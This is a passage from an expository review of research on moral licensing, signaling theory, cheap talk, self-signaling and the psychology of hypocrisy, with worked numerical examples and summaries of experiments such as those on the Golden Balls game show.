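Earlier meta-analyses had included only studies in which the researchers expected licensing, which left out most of the evidence for consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included any experiment in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to behave well or badly. The 217 effects they collected, from 31,242 people, averaged close to zero (*g* = 0.04).

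The average combines two opposing effects. Studies in which the later act was bad, such as cheating or expressing prejudice, showed licensing (*g* = 0.25). Studies that used the foot-in-the-door technique with requests for help showed consistency, an effect of 0.44 in the opposite direction. In the remaining studies, where the later act was good, such as giving to charity, an earlier good deed made almost no difference.

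Only the consistency result, the foot-in-the-door effect, held up well when the team corrected for missing studies. The corrected licensing effect was −0.04 by one method and 0.004 by the other, neither distinguishable from zero, while the foot-in-the-door effect was 0.47 under the selection model. However, the foot-in-the-door studies involve only one kind of good deed, agreeing to help someone who asks. They also tend to be older and smaller than the licensing studies, and unpublished failures from the 1970s are hard to find.

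The pattern matches neither account of how licensing works. The moral credits account predicts no licensing when a later bad act blatantly contradicts the good deed, but studies that seemed to fit this description showed an effect of 0.25 before correction. The moral credentials account predicts licensing when the acts are related and the later one is ambiguous, but the studies Ferguson's team put in this category showed consistency instead. Deciding which acts are ambiguous takes some judgment. The team had treated failing to do good as more ambiguous than doing harm. When they reclassified the studies by whether participants had a plausible excuse, both effects disappeared, so neither classification showed licensing where the accounts predicted it.

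Most licensing experiments also give people little real choice about the good deed. Nearly everyone picks the star applicant, and participants in the writing exercises follow instructions. In *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026) tested whether choice matters, though they started with a bad act. In the registered design, some participants could take money intended for a charity, while for others a computer decided at random whether they received it. Everyone then worked on a task, once for their own benefit and once for the charity's. Participants balanced one act against the other only if they had chosen to take the money themselves.

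This suggests that people keep something like a moral account, but only for acts they feel responsible for. Licensing experiments may have failed because their good deeds were too trivial to count. But making up for a bad act is different from using a good act to excuse a later bad one, and guilt could explain the extra work without any account. To defend licensing, researchers would need to show that a good deed people freely choose makes them behave worse later. Self-perception theory predicts the opposite, because people should learn more about what kind of person they are from a deed they chose freely.

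### What one good deed tells a learner

Licensing experiments test whether doing a good deed causes people to behave worse afterward, which is a narrower question than what a good deed predicts about someone's behavior. Researchers randomly assign who gets to do the good deed, so the two groups have the same character on average. Outside the laboratory, people who care more about doing good deeds are more likely to do them. So even if licensing is real, a good deed can be evidence that someone will behave well.

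By a rough calculation, a small licensing effect would weaken the evidence that a good deed provides about later behavior, while a large one would reverse it. Suppose that two good acts have a correlation of 0.2, apart from any licensing. About 56% of the people who do better than average at the first opportunity will then do so at the second, compared with 44% of everyone else. A licensing effect of 0.15, as in the Many Labs replication, would reduce the 56% to about 50%, which is still above 44%, so the good deed would remain a mildly encouraging sign. An effect of 0.51 would reduce it to about 36%, and an observer should then expect worse of someone who had just done good than of someone who hadn't.

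The best current estimate of licensing is close to zero for conduct that nobody sees, so a learner has no reason to think less of a person for having just been generous. The effect is less certain when the person knows the learner is there, as when a child watches a parent or an interviewer takes notes. If Rotella and colleagues are right, a good deed might be followed by a lapse in these situations. But the evidence for that comes from only 11 effects in small samples, and foot-in-the-door studies suggest that people asked for more help will usually keep giving it. A learner should probably treat a good deed done in front of her as weaker evidence than the same deed done in private, but not as a warning.

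The reason for the good deed also matters. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they weren't racist. This literature has replicated poorly, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the good deed and the later lapse have a common cause, and the lapse would follow even if the good deed did nothing to license it. In that case, an observer who knows that a manager is about to reject a Black applicant should learn very little from hearing him praise diversity that morning.

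## When stated morality is cheap talk and when it is informative

A manager may praise diversity and then turn down a Black applicant. The praise requires no sacrifice, whether or not the manager means it, so a listener has trouble telling sincere managers from insincere ones. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with examples about jobs and wages. Their answer is that a statement about values can be informative if it requires a greater sacrifice from insincere people than from sincere ones, or if people who lack the value would rather not have a reputation for it.

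### Signals that cost more to fake

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell which applicants are productive before hiring them. In a version of his example, half the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. Anyone can buy education, but it doesn't make them more productive. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive applicants 0.5, partly because the more productive applicants find studying easier.

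Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs a less productive applicant 1.5, which would leave her with 0.5, so she skips it and takes the wage of 1. It costs a more productive applicant 0.75, which leaves him with 1.25, so he buys it. The employer is therefore right to assume that educated applicants are more productive, and nobody has a reason to change what they do.

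Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because different kinds of people send different signals and an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone sends the same signal, so the observer can't. If the employer required only 0.4 units and assumed that anyone with less was unproductive, both kinds of applicant would get the education. The employer would learn nothing from it, but each applicant would be worse off without it. Spence points out that a job requirement can last indefinitely this way without serving any function.

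A costly signal is informative only if it costs more for people who lack the trait, and even that may not be enough. For example, if education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would cost too little to deter less productive applicants, and three would cost more than productive applicants were willing to pay.

Sorting people can also be wasteful. The productive applicants in the example end up with 1.25, but would have earned the average wage of 1.5 if education did not exist. Likewise, sincere people who have to prove their morality through conspicuous sacrifice may be worse off than if nobody had asked for proof.

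### Who says that fairness matters?

Saying "fairness matters" takes no effort, so if the statement costs selfish people more, the extra cost has to come later. Suppose anyone who says it to new acquaintances gains *B* in trust. If the speaker is selfish, the acquaintances find out with probability *q*, and she then loses *L*. On average, a selfish speaker gains

*B* − *qL*.

A fair speaker gains *B* because there is nothing to expose. The table assumes that the gain is 10, the chance of exposure is one in five, and 60% of people are fair.

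| | Penalty of 40 | Penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish speaker's gain in trust | 10 | 10 |
| Selfish speaker's expected loss | 8 | 12 |
| Selfish speaker's net result | +2 | −2 |
| Who says it | Everyone | Only fair people |
| Chance that a speaker is fair | 60% | 100% |

The speaker's words tell the listener nothing about her if the penalty is 40, but they show whether she is sincere if it is 60. The threshold is *B*/*q*, the gain from lying divided by the chance of exposure. It is 50 here and would rise to 100 if exposure were half as likely. When nobody can ever find out, as with Batson's unobserved coin, no penalty is large enough to make the words informative. Tang and colleagues' dictator games fit this account, since selfish players faked fewer even splits when they knew that the truth would come out.

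The example keeps *B* fixed for simplicity, but a listener who knows that selfish people are copying the fair ones should trust every speaker less. Suppose a speaker gains 10 if the listener is certain she is fair, proportionally less if the listener has doubts, and nothing if she stays quiet. With a penalty of 40, universal copying would reduce the gain to 6, which is less than the expected loss of 8. Some selfish people would then stop making the statement, until 80% of the remaining speakers were fair and the gain was exactly 8. In a group of 100, all 60 fair people and 15 of the 40 selfish ones would speak. Hearing the statement would raise the listener's estimate that a speaker is fair from 60% to 80%, so it would be informative but not proof.

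Fair people may also have lapses to hide, and acquaintances may mistake a weak-willed person's lapse for hypocrisy. If there is a 5% chance of that, a penalty of 60 gives her an expected penalty of 3, and she still speaks up. A penalty of 250 would raise the expected penalty to 12.5, and she would keep quiet about a value she really holds. Harsher penalties therefore don't always make moral talk more useful to a learner. They separate people who expect to live up to a standard from people who don't, but some people who expect to fall short still believe in the standard.

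All of this depends on listeners penalizing hypocrites, and experiments suggest that they do. The penalty can include lost future trust. Spence limited his model to people who enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. By contrast, a neighbor who will share her opinions for the next twenty years has more to lose from an insincere one than a stranger on a train does.

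Some people also dislike lying enough to avoid it even when they can't be caught. *Deception and Reciprocity* describes a conjecture by the economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik that people either never lie or lie whenever they prefer the result. If half the selfish people in the example refused to lie, 80 people would say that fairness matters and 60 of them would mean it. A listener would then learn something even if liars couldn't be caught. The conjecture is probably too simple, because some participants in the die-roll games lied without claiming the highest prize. But the games show that many people give up money to avoid a false report, which makes ordinary talk more informative than a theory of purely selfish speakers predicts.

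### When people have no reason to pretend

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that a message can deserve belief even if it takes nothing to send and can't be verified. In one of their examples, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant named Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. She would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability were high and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it were low, so she tells the company the truth. In another version, the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor her work, so she wants that job regardless of her ability. The company then learns nothing from her claim to be highly able.

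Most moral talk tells us little about the speaker, since nearly everybody wants to seem fair. Some of it is more informative, because a reputation for holding a value can bring demands that are harder to meet for people who don't hold it. If a woman tells her colleagues that she cares about homelessness, they may ask her to spend her Saturdays at a shelter. Someone who doesn't care would find the invitations a nuisance, and so has a reason not to make the claim.

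Online sellers seem to communicate in a similar way. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less to sell quickly. A patient seller could just as easily list at a round number, but it would attract lower offers than she wants.

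Whether people tell the truth about themselves can also depend on what happens to those who admit to falling short. *Participation* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2009) reports experiments in which some participants had a hidden lack of talent. Communication helped when these participants could share in an outcome that left everyone better off, but it was "completely ineffective" when they could not. By the same reasoning, a charity that accepts only the fully devoted should expect every applicant to claim full devotion. It would probably get more honest answers if it also had a use for people willing to give an hour a month.

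People's interests often overlap only partly. Someone might want others to think her a little more moral than she is, but not so much more that they expect sacrifices she won't make. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker in this position can still convey something, as long as she speaks vaguely. (The original proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected without changing the theorem.)

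Suppose people's real commitment to fairness is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each person wants others to believe that hers is 10 points higher than it is. Precise claims can't work, because if listeners took every number at face value, everyone would add 10, and if listeners subtracted 10 to compensate, everyone would add 20. But suppose people can say only "I care a bit" or "I care a lot," and those with a commitment above 30 say "a lot." Listeners then attribute the average of each group to its members, which is 15 for those who say "a bit" and 65 for those who say "a lot." A person at 25 wants listeners to believe 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she admits that she cares only a bit.

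The cutoff of 30 comes from finding the person who is equally happy with either answer. If the cutoff is *t* and people want to exaggerate by *b* points, the person at the cutoff wants a belief of *t* + *b*, which has to lie halfway between the two group averages, *t*/2 and (100 + *t*)/2. Solving for the cutoff gives

*t* = 50 − 2*b*.

When *b* reaches 25, the cutoff falls to 0, so everyone says "a lot" and the answer conveys no information. With 10 points of exaggeration, answers can convey at most two categories. A learner who asks people to rate their own morality on a fine scale may therefore get answers that only distinguish the low end from the rest.

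A listener can also ignore everything people say about their values. Speakers then have no reason to choose their words carefully, which makes it reasonable to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always possible. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. In practice, they say, people start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" This is a better rule for moral talk than total cynicism, because listeners who assume that moral talk carries no information can cause speakers to stop providing any.

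### Learning about the audience

Even a statement that everyone makes shows what the audience rewards, because selfish people would otherwise not bother to make it. If the audience admired ruthlessness, selfish people would claim to be ruthless. Similarly, if a politician praises thrift in one town and generosity in the next, her speeches may reveal nothing about her own views, but they are decent evidence of how she thinks the towns differ.

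Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) describes a survey in which Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson asked about 1,300 people what mattered to them in a car. Respondents put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom. When asked what their neighbors or average compatriots really cared about, they gave nearly the reverse ranking. They evidently agreed on which answer sounded better but doubted that other people lived by it.

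Speakers therefore reveal what they believe the audience rewards, and that belief can be wrong. Everyone in an office might praise working long hours because each person thinks the others admire it. A newcomer would conclude that the office values long hours, even though nobody does. Spence explains how such a mistake can persist. If every applicant gets the credential, employers never meet anyone without it, so they never discover that they were wrong about such people. Similarly, if nobody in the office criticizes long hours, nobody finds out how the others would react.

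A moral statement is better evidence about the speaker when the audience dislikes it. A trader who tells colleagues that a profitable deal is unfair to the customer may lose their goodwill, and a selfish trader has no reason to risk that. But an observer has to identify the intended audience, because a remark that offends everyone in the room may be meant for admirers who will hear about it later.

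### Esteem and good deeds

Deeds can be signals too, and unlike talk they usually cost something. Bénabou and Tirole model a person who decides whether to do something good, such as give blood, when she cares about the deed itself, its cost and what others will think. In a simplified form without money, she does it if

*v* − *c* + *xm*(*A* − *N*) > 0.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to do a good deed. She places value *v* on the deed, and its cost is *c*. The deed's visibility is *x*, and *m* is how much she cares about esteem. Observers can't see *v*, so they estimate it from what people do. Their estimate is *A* for people who do the deed and *N* for people who don't.

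Suppose *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cost is 0.8. If nobody can see the deed, only the 20% of people with a *v* above 0.8 do it. If the deed is visible enough that *xm* is 0.6, esteem adds 0.3 to the benefit, because *A* − *N* is always 0.5 when values are spread evenly. Everyone with a *v* above 0.5 then does the deed.

| | Unseen | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share who do the deed | 20% | 50% |
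| Average *v* of those who do it | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average *v* of those who don't | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The audience more than doubles the number of good deeds, but it makes each one weaker evidence of good values. It also makes a refusal stronger evidence of poor values, because the person refused even though they could have gained esteem. In this model, a learner who happens to discover an anonymous donation should think better of the donor than if the donor's name had been on a plaque.

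The same formula shows why moral statements are easy to copy. If a statement does no good by itself and takes no effort, *v* and *c* both drop out, leaving only the wish for esteem.

People differ in how much they care about esteem, which makes visible deeds even harder to interpret. A large public gift might come from a generous person or a vain one. Bénabou and Tirole show that observers therefore give each deed less credit, which limits what publicity can achieve. In their main example, when visibility is already high, the total increase in contributions due to the wish for esteem grows only with the cube root of visibility, so doubling that increase requires eight times as much visibility.

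Payment can also make a good deed less informative about a person's motives. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the fee to a cancer charity. Among men, the rates were 28% without payment, 37% with it, and 33% with the charity option. If women care more about seeming compassionate, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest, the payment may have deterred them by making the donation look like a way to earn $7. However, Bénabou and Tirole applied this explanation to results they already had, and each group was small because the 238 participants were divided by sex and condition.

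The introduction of voting by mail in Switzerland made voting easier but made it harder for neighbors to see who had voted. Patricia Funk found that overall turnout didn't rise, and that turnout fell in small communities. A plausible reason for the decline, despite the added convenience, is that some people there had been voting partly because others would notice if they stayed home.

People can also be motivated mainly by the fear of losing esteem. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish the honor people gain by doing something good from the stigma of not doing it. Where only a few people have very poor values, everyone else wants to avoid resembling them, and stigma is the stronger motive. This probably describes the most common moral statements. Saying that lying is wrong barely improves a person's reputation, but refusing to say so would alarm people. A learner can therefore infer more from a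 rare refusal than from a routine endorsement.

### When the audience is oneself

The coin flippers had no stranger to impress, and many people are generous when they believe nobody is watching. Bénabou and Tirole explain such behavior by treating the person as her own audience. She may know fairly well why she is giving to charity at the time, but later she forgets her motives or remembers them in a flattering way. The deed is easier to remember, so she uses it to judge what kind of person she is. Because she expects to do this, she gives partly to leave herself favorable evidence. Economists call this self-signaling. The mathematics is the same as before, except that *x* now reflects the chance that she will forget her motives.

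This model can help clarify the dispute between Batson and May over whether private rationalizing shows moral integrity. A person who cares about fairness has a high *v*, and a person who wants to think of herself as fair has a high *m*. She can have either without the other, and each makes her more likely to act fairly in private. They differ when she finds a way to be selfish that she won't hold against herself, because then only a high *v* still gives her a reason to be fair.

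*Actions and the self* (Regner and Matthey, 2017) describes how Bénabou and Tirole developed the theory in 2011. A person may invest in her identity by doing something generous, especially when it costs little. But she may also decide that the circumstances excuse a selfish choice, so it reveals nothing about her. When a gift might not reach its recipient, these two possibilities predict opposite behavior. Offering €5 costs less on average if the giver might keep the money, so someone who wants proof of her own generosity should offer more. Someone looking for an excuse can tell herself that the gift may fail anyway, and offer less.

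To compare these predictions, Regner and Matthey ran a trust game with 128 students. One player could send up to €10 to a second player, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Second players made this decision several times, for returns that were certain to arrive and for returns with a 10% or 20% chance of failing. Half the sessions added a 50% chance. If a return failed, the second player kept the money. When the return became uncertain, about twice as many second players lowered their offers as raised them. At the end, they could choose which version would count, and a substantial share of those who had returned money chose one that favored themselves.

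Regner and Matthey note that some of the players who offered more may have been trying to make up for the returns that would fail, rather than signaling to themselves, so the result supports excuse-making better than it supports investment in identity. Earlier tests of self-signaling were also mixed. Zachary Grossman found no conclusive evidence that people give more when the gift is less likely to go through, and neither did Joël van der Weele and Ferdinand von Siemens in a separate test. A later experiment by Grossman and van der Weele, on people who choose not to learn how their actions affect others, did support a self-signaling model.

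Since the 2011 theory allows for both generosity and excuses, it can explain almost any of these results after the fact. A stronger test would first measure whether people think a given choice reveals their character, and then predict whether they will be generous or make excuses.

If self-signaling is real, privacy does not guarantee sincerity. A person answering an anonymous questionnaire or writing in a diary has no outside audience, but she may still say things that let her think well of herself. A learner can trust such sources more than a public speech, but shouldn't treat them as a direct record of what someone values.

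### Promises before a choice

Games with a chance to talk first provide a more direct test of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose high or low effort in a joint project:

| | Partner makes high effort | Partner makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan makes high effort | Susan 7, partner 7 | Susan 5, partner 8 |
| Susan makes low effort | Susan 8, partner 5 | Susan 6, partner 6 |

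Susan earns 1 more from low effort whatever her partner does. She also wants him to choose high effort whatever she plans to do, so she would promise high effort either way. If both players care only about these payoffs, the promise is worthless and both will choose low effort.

Meta-analyses by David Sally in 1995 and Daniel Balliet in 2010 both found that people cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can communicate. Balliet found a larger effect for talking face to face than for written messages. Bhattacharya cites several more recent experiments showing that nonbinding promises can be informative and increase cooperation.

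One explanation is that people dislike breaking promises. Even a mild dislike would be enough for Susan. If breaking her word feels as bad as losing 2, she should keep it no matter what her partner does. Another explanation is that people want to cooperate as long as the other person does, which Farrell and Rabin think describes how people play for moderate stakes. Talking then helps by reassuring both sides. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that reassurance shouldn't work, because someone who plans to let her partner down would offer it too. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that this was a strong objection but suspected that talk would help anyway, and the experiments mostly support them.

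An observer can learn different things from Susan's promise depending on which of these explanations is true. If she keeps her word out of respect for promises, she may be just as reliable with a partner who cheats, but if she is reciprocating, she will stop keeping her word when her partner stops keeping his.

Higher cooperation after talking doesn't show that listeners can tell who will cooperate, because conversation might make everyone somewhat more cooperative. To find out whether particular statements are credible, researchers have studied the British television show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports that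 the stakes varied widely and averaged over $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over amounts that would normally seem consequential but looked tiny on the show.

Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, examined what contestants said before choosing to split or steal. They suspected that contestants who planned to steal would avoid outright lies and prefer statements they could later interpret as true, so they classified statements by whether they were explicit and unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I'll split if you do" adds a condition, and "I'm not a greedy person" leaves the intention implicit. Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to split.

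The show differs from most private moral decisions because a national audience sees every broken promise, so an evasive remark protects a contestant's reputation as well as her conscience. The study shows that wording helps to identify people who will cooperate. Because the contestants chose their own words, it doesn't show that persuading someone to make an explicit promise will make her keep it.

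A statement can also mislead by making the speaker look worse than he is. Brams and Mor (2019), in *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"*, analyze an episode in which a contestant announced that he would steal and then share the money after the show. If the other contestant believed him, stealing would leave them both with nothing, while splitting left some hope of a share. The other man split, and so did the contestant who had said he would steal.

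Professed values usually resemble the evasive statements more than the explicit ones. A student who says that fairness matters has not said she will abide by a coin flip, so if she takes the better task, she can tell herself her statement was still true. A learner who can ask questions should ask her what she will do if the coin comes up in the stranger's favor. Her answer will still be cheap talk, but she will find it harder to reinterpret later. If she avoids answering, that may be more informative than what she said about fairness.

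## Condemning others: false signals, double standards and virtue signaling

A student who complains that a classmate kept the better task for himself says nothing about her own values or conduct, but her listeners will probably assume that she would have acted better. Experiments suggest that listeners trust this kind of criticism more than a direct claim to be good, and that they resent it when the critic turns out to do the same thing.

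### What listeners infer from condemnation

The psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal. Someone who condemns an act implies that she doesn't do it. Other explanations seem just as natural, since hypocrites are also inconsistent, may lack self-control, and evidently know that what they do is wrong. The paper reports five studies designed to distinguish these explanations.

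The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first study, in which 619 people read about doping on a track team, cheating on a chemistry exam, a missed deadline and an affair. In some versions a particular character condemned the act, and in others someone else did. Participants thought better of the character for condemning it only when they knew nothing about her own behavior, because they were using her words as a substitute for evidence of how she behaved.

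In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying she didn't do it. This may be because a denial is obviously self-serving, while criticism seems to be about someone else.

The third study measured reactions to false signals. The 451 participants read about characters who, for example, discussed an acquaintance's illegal music downloads and then downloaded music illegally themselves. The table shows how favorably participants rated these characters, along with the results of a later replication with 338 people.

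| What the character did before the act | Original rating | Replication rating |
|---|---|---|
| Called it morally wrong | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Denied doing it | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| Said nothing | 44.8 | 46.7 |

Lying clearly hurt a character's reputation in both samples (*d* = 0.57 and 0.66). The extra penalty for hypocrisy was small in the original study (*d* = 0.26) and smaller still in the replication (*d* = 0.08), where it could easily have been due to chance. But the replication had too few people to rule out an effect of the original size. It is therefore fairly certain that people think worse of a hypocrite than of someone who does the same thing without condemning it, but less certain that they think worse of a hypocrite than of a liar.

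The fourth study, the most important for the theory, introduced "honest hypocrites," who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it. They are as inconsistent as other hypocrites and no better at controlling themselves, but they don't mislead anyone. Participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The fifth study tested whether any confession would help, perhaps by making a person seem humble. Its hypocrites confessed to a different but equally serious wrong, and participants did not forgive them.

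These two results make it hard to explain the penalty by inconsistency or weakness of will alone. False signals may not fully explain it either, because O'Connor and colleagues found that people saw hypocrisy even in a tobacco worker whose anonymous gift could not have misled anybody.

An honest hypocrite, who admits to doing what she condemns, is an unusually good source for a learner. Her admission gives up the reputation that condemnation would have earned her, so she has less reason to be insincere. She also tells the learner where her conduct falls short.

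*On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, which reports six studies with 3,545 participants, found that people who say lying is sometimes okay, and behave accordingly, can be penalized more than hypocrites. An earlier paper, *When Hypocrisy is Rewarded* (2021), found that few people endorse absolute honesty themselves, yet people reward others for saying that lying is never okay, even when those others lie.

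The difference between an honest hypocrite and a flexible person seems to be that the hypocrite endorses a strict rule but admits to breaking it, while the flexible person endorses a weaker rule. If audiences reward endorsing the strict rule, people have a reason to endorse it whatever they believe. A learner who hears someone say that lying is always wrong should therefore be fairly confident that the speaker disapproves of most lies, but much less confident that the speaker disapproves of all of them.

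### Why people might punish inconsistency

The condemnation of hypocrites is odd in two ways. Professing good values usually counts in a person's favor, but it makes a hypocrite's bad deed look worse. Critics of a hypocrite also often don't object to the deed itself. The University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) points out that right-leaning commentators criticize the environmentalist Al Gore for his big home and jet travel, though they don't mind when other people live that way.

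The philosopher Alexander Schaefer and the independent scholar Matthew Jeffers think both features make sense if the penalty helps keep moral talk honest. In their model, a vegan organization is hiring for a comfortable job. Chance determines whether the applicant is a committed vegan or a meat eater, and only she knows which. She tells the interviewer either that she believes in veganism or that she finds eating meat acceptable, and he then decides whether to hire her. The table gives the payoffs for the main cases, listing the applicant's first.

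| Applicant | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan who says so | 1, 1 | 0, *a* |
| Meat eater who says so | 1, 0 | 0, *a* |
| Meat eater who claims to be vegan | 1 − *c*, 0 | −*c*, *a* |

Here *a* is what the interviewer gets from hiring nobody, which is between 0 and 1, and *c* is the expected penalty for hypocrisy.

Suppose 60% of applicants are vegans and *a* is 0.7. Without a penalty, meat eaters lose nothing by claiming to be vegan. If every applicant says this, hiring one is worth 0.6 to the interviewer on average. He does better by hiring nobody, which also hurts the real vegans. If *c* is greater than 1, meat eaters would rather tell the truth. The interviewer can then hire everyone who claims to be vegan, and his average payoff rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

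The penalty for hypocrisy has these odd features because it has to deter people from lying about their values. If good words made up for bad deeds, lying would be safer, and if only committed vegans punished fake vegans, most fakes would have little to fear. The model also fits people's leniency toward honest hypocrites, who don't make it harder to tell vegans from meat eaters.

Some people care much less than others about their reputations, so no realistic penalty will deter every hypocrite. Punishing people also takes effort and damages relationships, so Schaefer and Jeffers don't recommend the harshest possible penalty. They present the theory as the best explanation of known facts and call for experiments to test it against rival theories. Many accusations come from political opponents, who have little interest in making the other side more trustworthy, and this is a difficulty for the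 theory. Schaefer and Jeffers reply that such an accusation can still deter other hypocrites, whatever the accuser's motives.

Piovarchy, in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, applies similar reasoning to blame. Many people will cooperate only if they expect enough others to do so. If one person stops paying taxes, a neighbor who pays only if everyone else does may stop too, and a second neighbor, who would have tolerated one cheat but not two, may then stop as well. Blame helps prevent this by showing that the blamer is committed to the rule and will enforce it. It is credible because the blamer risks losing a useful relationship or provoking retaliation, and someone who didn't care about the rule would be less likely to take that risk.

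A hypocritical blamer signals a commitment to the rules without having it. If enough people do this, Piovarchy argues, observers can no longer tell who will follow the rules and may start to ignore blame. That gives everyone an interest in objecting to hypocritical blame, even when the person blamed did something wrong.

The main competing theory, from the philosophers Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, is that hypocrites lose the right to blame because they treat themselves as exceptions and so reject the moral equality of persons. Piovarchy raises several objections:

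- People who blame one stranger more than another for the same act also reject equality, but the usual complaint is that they should be consistent, not that they have no right to blame anyone.
- Admitting a fault tempers the objection to a hypocrite, although it doesn't make her standards any more equal.
- If a pastor condemns gay sex and turns out to have it himself, even people who think he had no right to condemn it in the first place object to his hypocrisy as well.

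Piovarchy's alternative is to judge critics by their commitment to the standard they invoke. A reformed thief can condemn theft, while someone who finances terrorism for profit can't credibly condemn the bombers, even if he would never plant a bomb. A vegetarian who once ate a steak is a borderline case because one lapse is weak evidence about commitment. This test is close to what a learner needs, since breaking a standard doesn't always count as proof that the person never held it.

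Piovarchy argues that the threat hypocrisy poses to moral communication is a reason to object even to a single hypocrite, who will hardly destroy the whole system alone. In the same way, basketball referees penalize a foul even when the player gained nothing by it, because the game works better with a general rule. The argument is weaker when it claims that unpunished hypocrisy would make people stop listening to blame. This is plausible, but the evidence Piovarchy cites for this kind of collapse concerns signaling systems in general, and moral talk has survived a great deal of hypocrisy.

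Hypocrisy might support cooperation in some circumstances. *The Social Maintenance of Cooperation through Hypocrisy* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2013) models a game in which players can donate to a common pool. Selfish players earn more because they don't donate, so selfishness spreads if others see what they did. If the selfish players claim to have donated, others attribute their success to cooperation, which spreads instead.

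The two kinds of model produce different results because the people in them use the information for different purposes. Someone choosing a partner needs to know who is lying, but someone deciding whom to imitate may behave better if he never learns that the richest man in town cheats on his taxes.

Moral posturing can also help hypocrites escape punishment by creating reasonable doubt, as the title of *On why hypocrisy thrives* (Lönnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz, 2015) suggests. For example, about 28% of people who reported winning a physical coin flip for the better task had lost and cheated, so someone who punished all of them would be punishing an honest person 72% of the time. There is no such doubt about people who took the better task without flipping.

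### Who minds hypocrisy most?

If the penalty for hypocrisy protects moral talk in general, it should not depend much on the observer's politics. Niella, Navajas and Deroy (2025) tested this in *Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal*, which reports two preregistered studies with 962 Americans. The later version of the paper sets out two opposing predictions. Supporters of climate policy might be harsher on hypocrites who embarrass their cause, or opponents might be harsher because hypocrisy lets them feel superior to people who lecture them.

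In the first study, 256 people read stories such as one about Sofia, who drove her car every day for a month. In one version she had told her coworkers how important it was to switch to bicycles, and in the other she lived in a city apartment. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), participants gave the hypocritical characters 2.53 on average and the others 4.44. Since 4 is the midpoint, on average they saw nothing wrong with the behavior unless the character had preached against it. The criticism of Al Gore follows the same pattern.

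In the second study, 706 people saw social media posts about politicians who, for example, promoted the fossil fuel industry. The penalty was smaller. Politicians who had also advocated climate protection averaged 2.83, compared with 3.49 for those who had advocated something unrelated.

In both studies, the penalty shrank as participants' support for climate policy grew. It fell by about 0.27 points in the first study and 0.12 in the second for each additional point on a seven-point support scale. Niella and colleagues conclude that strong supporters care more about what people do than about what they say. Strong supporters may instead have already considered the harmful acts very wrong, which left less room on the scale for hypocrisy to worsen their ratings.

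Participants also judged politicians from the other party more harshly, by a reported 0.57 points. That figure combines hypocritical acts with acts that were harmful but not hypocritical, so it is better evidence of general partisanship than of special anger at the other party's hypocrites.

The posts about hypocrisy made people angrier but did not detectably change how they divided $100 among an environmental charity, a charity that denies climate change and an unrelated one. The money was imaginary, although the researchers promised to carry out one participant's choices. None of the charities was connected to the politicians, so the test might have missed an effect on donations to a cause that a hypocrite represented.

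The larger penalty among people less supportive of climate policy fits a suggestion in *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* that people often accuse others of hypocrisy to dismiss a threatening message. If Sofia's coworkers don't want to give up their cars, her driving gives them a convenient reason to ignore her. Her driving may be good evidence about her commitment to the environment, but it is little evidence about whether her coworkers ought to cycle.

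### Harsher on others than on oneself

People can also hold others to a standard that they don't apply to themselves or their friends. In the best-known experiment on groups, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (*Moral hypocrisy*, 2007) found that people were more forgiving of a selfish act by a member of their own group than of the same act by an outsider.

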